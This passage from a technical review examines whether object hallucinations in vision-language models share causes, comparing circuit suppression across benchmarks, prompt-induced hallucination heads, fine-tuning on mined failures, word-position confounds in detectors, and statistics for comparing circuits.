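Two failures on the same image can have different causes. Suppose a photograph of a kitchen shows a toaster oven but no microwave. A model that answers "yes" to "Is there a microwave in the image?" may have mistaken the oven for one. If someone asks what colour the microwave is, the model may name a colour mainly because the question mentions a microwave. Failures on very different images might also share a cause. For example, the same components might cause PaliGemma to report a leopard in the image of beads and a model to report a backpack on the ski slope.

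For a causal study, two sets of failures have the same cause if the same components distinguish failures from correct answers in both sets, and changing those components corrects both sets about equally well. Other shared components don't show a common cause, because all false "yes" answers share the components that any answer needs. The existing evidence is less direct and comes from applying a circuit, a remedy or a detector developed on one kind of failure to another.

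### Applying a circuit to other questions

Liu and colleagues found circuits on POPE's adversarial split, then suppressed the same components, with the same settings, on the other two splits and on AMBER. AMBER has separate questions about which objects exist, how they relate and what attributes they have. The table shows the relative reduction in hallucination rate.

| Model | POPE adversarial | POPE popular | POPE random | AMBER existence | AMBER relations | AMBER attributes |
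|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52% | 45% | negligible | 10% | 36% | negligible |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 40% | 40% | negligible | 15% | 6% | rose 1.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 76% | 74% | 80% | 42% | 47% | 23% |
| InternVL3-8B | 64% | 65% | 60% | 15% | 39% | 17% |
| InternVL3-14B | 42% | 68% | 29% | negligible | rose 1.0 point | 3% |

"Negligible" means a change of less than one percentage point.

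Moving from the adversarial to the random split comes closest to the comparison needed here, since only the adversarial split chooses objects that are likely to mislead a model. Suppression worked about equally well on both splits in Llama and InternVL3-8B. But the random split has few failures to correct. The percentages work out to a drop from about 10 failures to 2 for Llama, 10 to 4 for InternVL3-8B and 7 to 5 for InternVL3-14B, and some of these may be label errors. The splits also share their images, so the comparison tests a change of object but not of scene.

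The AMBER results are harder to interpret because the correct answer to every AMBER question in this test is "no". A general push towards "no" would therefore lower the hallucination rate, and the missed objects counted earlier suggest that suppression causes such a push. Qwen3-VL's results provide some evidence against this explanation. Its rate of false answers about relations fell by 16.5 percentage points, while its rate for attributes barely changed. A general push should have reduced both, unless the model was much more confident in its wrong answers about attributes. Llama's results fit a general push better, since its hallucination rate fell in all six tests and its missed objects more than doubled.

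A general push should lower accuracy more clearly on POPE's random split, which has the same "yes" questions as the adversarial split but fewer hallucinations to remove. If suppression adds as many misses there as on the adversarial split, accuracy should fall by roughly 3 to 6 points in four of the five models (our calculation). Liu and colleagues report a drop of no more than 2 points for most models across the splits, which is hard to reconcile with this estimate. Publishing the missed objects for each split would resolve the discrepancy.

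The circuits of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3-8B transferred better to relations than to existence, which is also odd because a circuit for reporting absent objects should help most with questions about whether objects are present. Liu and colleagues suggest that errors about objects and relations both come from learned associations, while errors about attributes may come from imprecise vision. That could explain the weak results on attributes, but not why existence questions improved less than relation questions.

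As a simple control, a researcher could shift every logit margin by a constant large enough to match the reduction on the adversarial split, then apply the same shift to AMBER. If this reproduced the pattern in the table, the transfer would not be evidence of a shared circuit.

### Whether leading prompts act through their own components

In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues looked for the attention heads that make a model accept a false statement in its prompt. They first asked three models to count the objects in pictures where the number was known. When a model counted correctly, they asked it to describe one to five more objects than the picture contained, such as "the four waterlilies" in a picture of three. The prompt works like the leading questions described earlier, although an extra waterlily isn't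 strictly an object hallucination, because the picture does contain waterlilies.

The models usually gave the true number when there were two to four objects, but with more than four they increasingly accepted the false one, in up to 80 to 90 percent of cases.

To test a head, the researchers replaced its output $H_t$ at each token $t$ with its average over all $T$ tokens:

$$\tilde{H}_t = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T} H_s$$

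This removes what the head contributes about particular tokens, including the number in the prompt. They ranked the heads by how often this changed a false number to the true one, then removed the top three together in Qwen2-VL and the top ten together in the other two models.

| Measure, before → after removing the heads | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Janus-Pro-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the false number | 42.6% → 1.4% | 56.5% → 3.2% | 64.1% → 10.2% |
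| Gives the true number despite the prompt | 45.7% → 77.8% | 37.7% → 70.7% | 30.5% → 70.9% |
| Counts correctly when asked plainly | 76.9% → 81.2% | 78.5% → 79.3% | 80.3% → 79.4% |
| Accepts a false colour | 99.0% → 4.8% | 79.7% → 20.3% | 85.2% → 44.6% |
| POPE accuracy | 89.3% → 89.3% | 85.0% → 86.0% | 86.3% → 87.3% |

According to the paper's summary, removing the heads reduces these errors by at least 40 percent. The drop is 41 to 54 percentage points for numbers and 41 to 94 for colours. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers reduced errors about numbers by only 2 to 6 points. The colour results are especially useful because the researchers chose the heads using the counting task.

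The heads matter much less without a misleading prompt. Plain counting changed by about one point in two models and improved by 4.35 points in LLaVA-OneVision, so in that model the heads also interfere somewhat with ordinary counting. This is good evidence that misleading prompts act partly through components that matter much less for plain questions.

Accuracy on POPE is too coarse a measure to rule out a role for the heads in ordinary object hallucination, although the results seem to show none. Across POPE's three splits, LLaVA-OneVision gave 190 false "yes" answers to 9,000 questions. Preventing a third of them would raise accuracy by only 0.7 points, and a few extra missed objects could hide the gain. A direct test would be to remove the heads and count the false "yes" answers.

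The heads' location also suggests a cause in the language model. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision have different image encoders but the same underlying language model, and they share five of their ten most influential heads, including the top two. An error that starts with the encoder confusing a scooter with a motorcycle would presumably have a different cause.

The two causes may still interact. Rudman and colleagues found that models accepted the false number more often when they were less sure of the true one. The correlation was 0.46 in Janus-Pro and 0.37 in Qwen2-VL, but only 0.1 in LLaVA-OneVision. Weak visual evidence could therefore contribute to failures on both plain and leading questions, even if the leading question adds its own mechanism. Until someone tests the overlap, a causal study should analyse failures on leading questions separately.

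### Whether a remedy carries over

If training on mined failures also reduces other failures, the two may have a common cause. In the experiment by Augustin and colleagues described earlier, fine-tuning raised PaliGemma's accuracy by 11.6 points on DASH-B and 2.2 points on AMBER's existence questions but lowered it by 0.8 points on POPE.

Part of the improvement could again come from a stronger tendency to answer "no". A comparison supports this, using two versions of the training that differed in the photographs used to teach the model to keep recognizing objects that are present.

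| Measure | Before training | Objects photographed prominently | Some photographs from Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "no" on held-out DASH clusters | 0% | 77.7% | 57.6% |
| Accuracy, AMBER existence | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Present objects recognized, Objects365 | 69.0% | 56.6% | 73.0% |

The first version improved most on hallucination but lost 12.4 points on Objects365 objects, which often appear small in the picture. The second version, described earlier, improved less on hallucination but recognized more of the objects that were present than it had before training.

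In the most informative part of the experiment, the researchers held out one cluster of similar photographs for each object and trained PaliGemma on the others. Before training, it scored zero on the held-out photographs because the search had selected them for misleading it. Afterward, it scored 57.6 percent. Some answers would have flipped after almost any change to the model, just as 12 to 14 percent of PaliGemma's failures disappeared after a slight rewording, but the improvement is far larger than that. Training on some pictures that falsely suggest a leopard, for example, evidently helps with others that look different, which suggests a cause connected with the word or concept as well as with a particular kind of image.

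This doesn't show which components the failures share, because fine-tuning adjusts many parts of the network at once. The 11.6-point gain on DASH-B is also uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives PaliGemma's initial accuracy as 62.0 percent instead of 56.4. Both tables give the same initial rate for rejecting absent objects but different rates for recognizing present ones (86.4 and 97.7 percent), so the 90.0 percent after training could be an improvement or a decline.

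POPE's label errors make its small loss hard to interpret. The 0.8-point drop is 72 of 9,000 questions. If PaliGemma learned to stop calling a scooter a motorcycle, POPE would count each correction as a new error three times, once in each split, so 24 corrections would account for the entire loss. By the earlier estimate, PaliGemma had been wrong on about 29 such questions, so this is possible only if it corrected nearly all of them. New "no" answers to ambiguous questions could also contribute.

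In a separate test on COCO photographs, the trained model recognized 88.8 percent of the objects present, up from 84.0, so it may instead have said "yes" more often on POPE, including when the object was absent. Evaluating both versions of the model on RePOPE and reporting false "yes" answers separately from misses would settle which explanation is right.

### Late-caption errors and word position

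Hallucinations tend to come late in captions, so a difference in position can look like a difference in cause. Chen and colleagues, whose blank-image test appeared in the discussion of sampling, examined seven methods for detecting hallucinated objects, two that use only the model's output scores and five that use its internal values. Their main analysis covered six models' captions of 5,000 COCO images.

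The researchers compared these methods with a rule that uses only a word's position in the caption, divided by the caption's length. They measured each by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen hallucinated object as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 50 percent.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
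| Word position alone | 84.6% | 74.2% | 80.5% |
| Attention to the image (SVAR) | 81.4% | 79.3% | 81.3% |
| Attention to earlier caption words (PAS) | 83.4% | 77.1% | 81.2% |
| Similarity to the image and prompt (GLSim) | 82.8% | 64.7% | 79.5% |
| Uncertainty of the output (entropy) | 73.6% | 68.5% | 71.9% |

Word position beat all seven methods on LLaVA-1.5-13B and nearly matched the best of them on average, although it uses no information about the image or the object.

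A further experiment tested whether the detectors depend on an object's position in the text. The researchers either deleted the sentences before the object, which moved it closer to the start, or replaced them with uninformative sentences of similar length, which kept it in roughly the same place. Comparing the two separates the effect of position from the effect of the earlier text's meaning. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 93 percent of the drop in suspicion score after deletion for SVAR, 98 percent for PAS and 67 percent for GLSim.

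When the models were then asked to describe the smallest or least obvious objects first, LLaVA-1.5-13B hallucinated much earlier in its captions, and SVAR and PAS dropped to near chance. The declines were smaller in Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4.

These detectors find signals associated with hallucination, which need not be its causes. A patching study that compares hallucinated words with correct ones could also mistake an association for a cause. Suppose a component's effect grows by 0.01 standard deviations with each additional word, whether or not the next object is real. If hallucinated objects come 30 words later on average, the groups will differ by 0.3 standard deviations, enough to pass the threshold that Liu and colleagues used for their circuits. The component would appear to be part of a hallucination circuit only because hallucinated objects tend to come later in the text.

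If most of the collected errors occur late in captions, they therefore need to be compared with correct words from similar positions. The difference in position is also a reason not to compare the circuit behind these errors directly with one from yes/no questions, where the answer is always the first word.

Matching by position could hide part of the cause, since hallucinations may happen partly because the amount of model-written text grows. Changing the order of the description can help separate the effect of position from other causes. If a component still distinguishes hallucinated objects when the model mentions them early, word position alone doesn't explain the difference.

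### Different causes within one source

The blank-image test suggests that even failures from the same captions can have different causes. Chen and colleagues split LLaVA-1.5-13B's hallucinated objects into those it still predicted when given a grey image and those it didn't. On the first group, all five internal detectors outperformed the two that use only output scores. On the second, the internal detectors had no consistent advantage, and some did worse than the output scores.

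The first group may still depend on the image. The model had its caption up to the hallucinated word, which it had generated from the real image. If that text mentions a kitchen counter and a sink, it may be enough to suggest a microwave.

Yes/no questions avoid this problem because the model hasn't written anything yet. Suppose the model wrongly answers "yes" to two questions, each with a logit margin of −1. When a grey image replaces the photograph, the margin is −2 for the first question and +4 for the second. In the first case, the question alone is enough to produce the error, and the photograph slightly reduces the model's preference for "yes". In the second, something in the photograph changes a clear "no" into a "yes".

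This check takes only one additional run per failure, so it is worth doing before patching. If most mined failures were of the second kind and most ordinary ones of the first, we would already have reason to doubt that they share a cause. However, a grey image is unusual input, and small differences between the margins may mean little.

Liu and colleagues provide another hint that failures from a single source may have different causes. For each component in the hallucination pathway, they measured how its activations during hallucinations differed from the average during correct answers. The most important direction captured only 45 to 69 percent of this variation, depending on the model. Several causes could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary differences between photographs. Applying the same calculation to the correct answers would help distinguish these explanations.

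### Comparing circuits from different sources

No study in this section compares circuits found separately on mined and ordinary failures. A direct test would compare circuits in one model for failures from three sources: benchmark errors with corrected labels, photographs found by searching, and sampled captions. Each source would need its own correct answers as controls. Sampled captions would also need to be compared with the model's usual greedy captions of the same photographs, since a circuit for captions could differ from one for yes/no questions even if the failures had the same cause.

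One measure of overlap between two circuits $A$ and $B$ is the Jaccard index, the number of components in both divided by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A low index doesn't necessarily mean that the causes differ, because the index also depends on the effect-size threshold. When Liu and colleagues raised their threshold from 0.30 to 0.35, the hallucination pathway of InternVL3-14B shrank from 16 components to 9. Comparing these two pathways gives an index of 0.56, even though the model and data are the same.

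Random halves of one source show how much overlap to expect when the causes are the same. If each sample detects a relevant component with probability $p$, independently of the other sample, and there are no false detections, the expected index is roughly $p/(2-p)$. The chances of detecting an effect of 0.3 calculated earlier give these values:

| Failures in each sample | Chance of detecting a component | Expected overlap |
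|---|---|---|
| 131 | about 80% | 0.67 |
| 71 | about 50% | 0.33 |
| 12 | about 9% | 0.05 |

With 71 failures per sample, two identical circuits would appear to share only a third of their components, so an overlap of 0.3 between ordinary and searched failures would not be evidence of a difference. All samples should be the same size, and similar photographs should stay in the same half of a split.

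The researcher can avoid thresholds by correlating the effects of all components across sources and correcting for noise:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}}$$

Here $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between sources, and $r_{AA}$ and $r_{BB}$ are the correlations between random halves of each source. If $r_{AB} = 0.45$, $r_{AA} = 0.60$ and $r_{BB} = 0.50$, the corrected correlation is 0.82, so the sources would be much more similar than the raw 0.45 suggests.

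The next step is to suppress each circuit and measure the effect on ordinary failures that played no part in finding any of them. To exclude a general push towards "no", each failure needs a matching question about a present object that the model correctly answers with a "yes" of similar strength. The specific effect is the difference between the two changes in logit margin:

$$\Delta m_{\text{specific}} = \Delta m_{\text{absent object}} - \Delta m_{\text{present object}}$$

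If suppression raises the margin by 2.0 on the failures and 1.8 on the matching questions, only 0.2 of the effect is specific to hallucination.

The suppression results should count for more than the overlap, because the components in each pathway largely duplicate one another and two circuits could have the same effect while sharing few components. If suppressing the circuit found on searched photographs corrects ordinary failures as effectively as suppressing an equally large circuit found on ordinary failures, the search has produced useful data, even if the circuits' components differ. If it corrects new failures found by the search but not ordinary ones, the search has probably found a different cause.

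About 60 held-out failures could be enough to detect a substantial difference. For example, if the ordinary circuit corrected 15 failures that the searched circuit missed, and the searched circuit corrected 3 that the ordinary one missed, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.008. Together with two halves of 131 failures each, the held-out set would bring the total to 322 ordinary failures. Finding that many at the rate estimated for InternVL2.5-78B would take roughly 2,500 to 3,100 photographs with three adversarial questions each.

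Computing time is less of an obstacle for smaller models. Liu and colleagues needed 2 to 18 hours to patch 1,000 questions on models with up to 14 billion parameters. A researcher could first run a check that needs less computation, by training a simple classifier to recognize mined failures from the model's internal values and then testing it on ordinary failures. The classifier should be measured by AUROC instead of accuracy, because if only 13 percent of the answers are failures, a classifier that always predicts "correct" is right 87 percent of the time.
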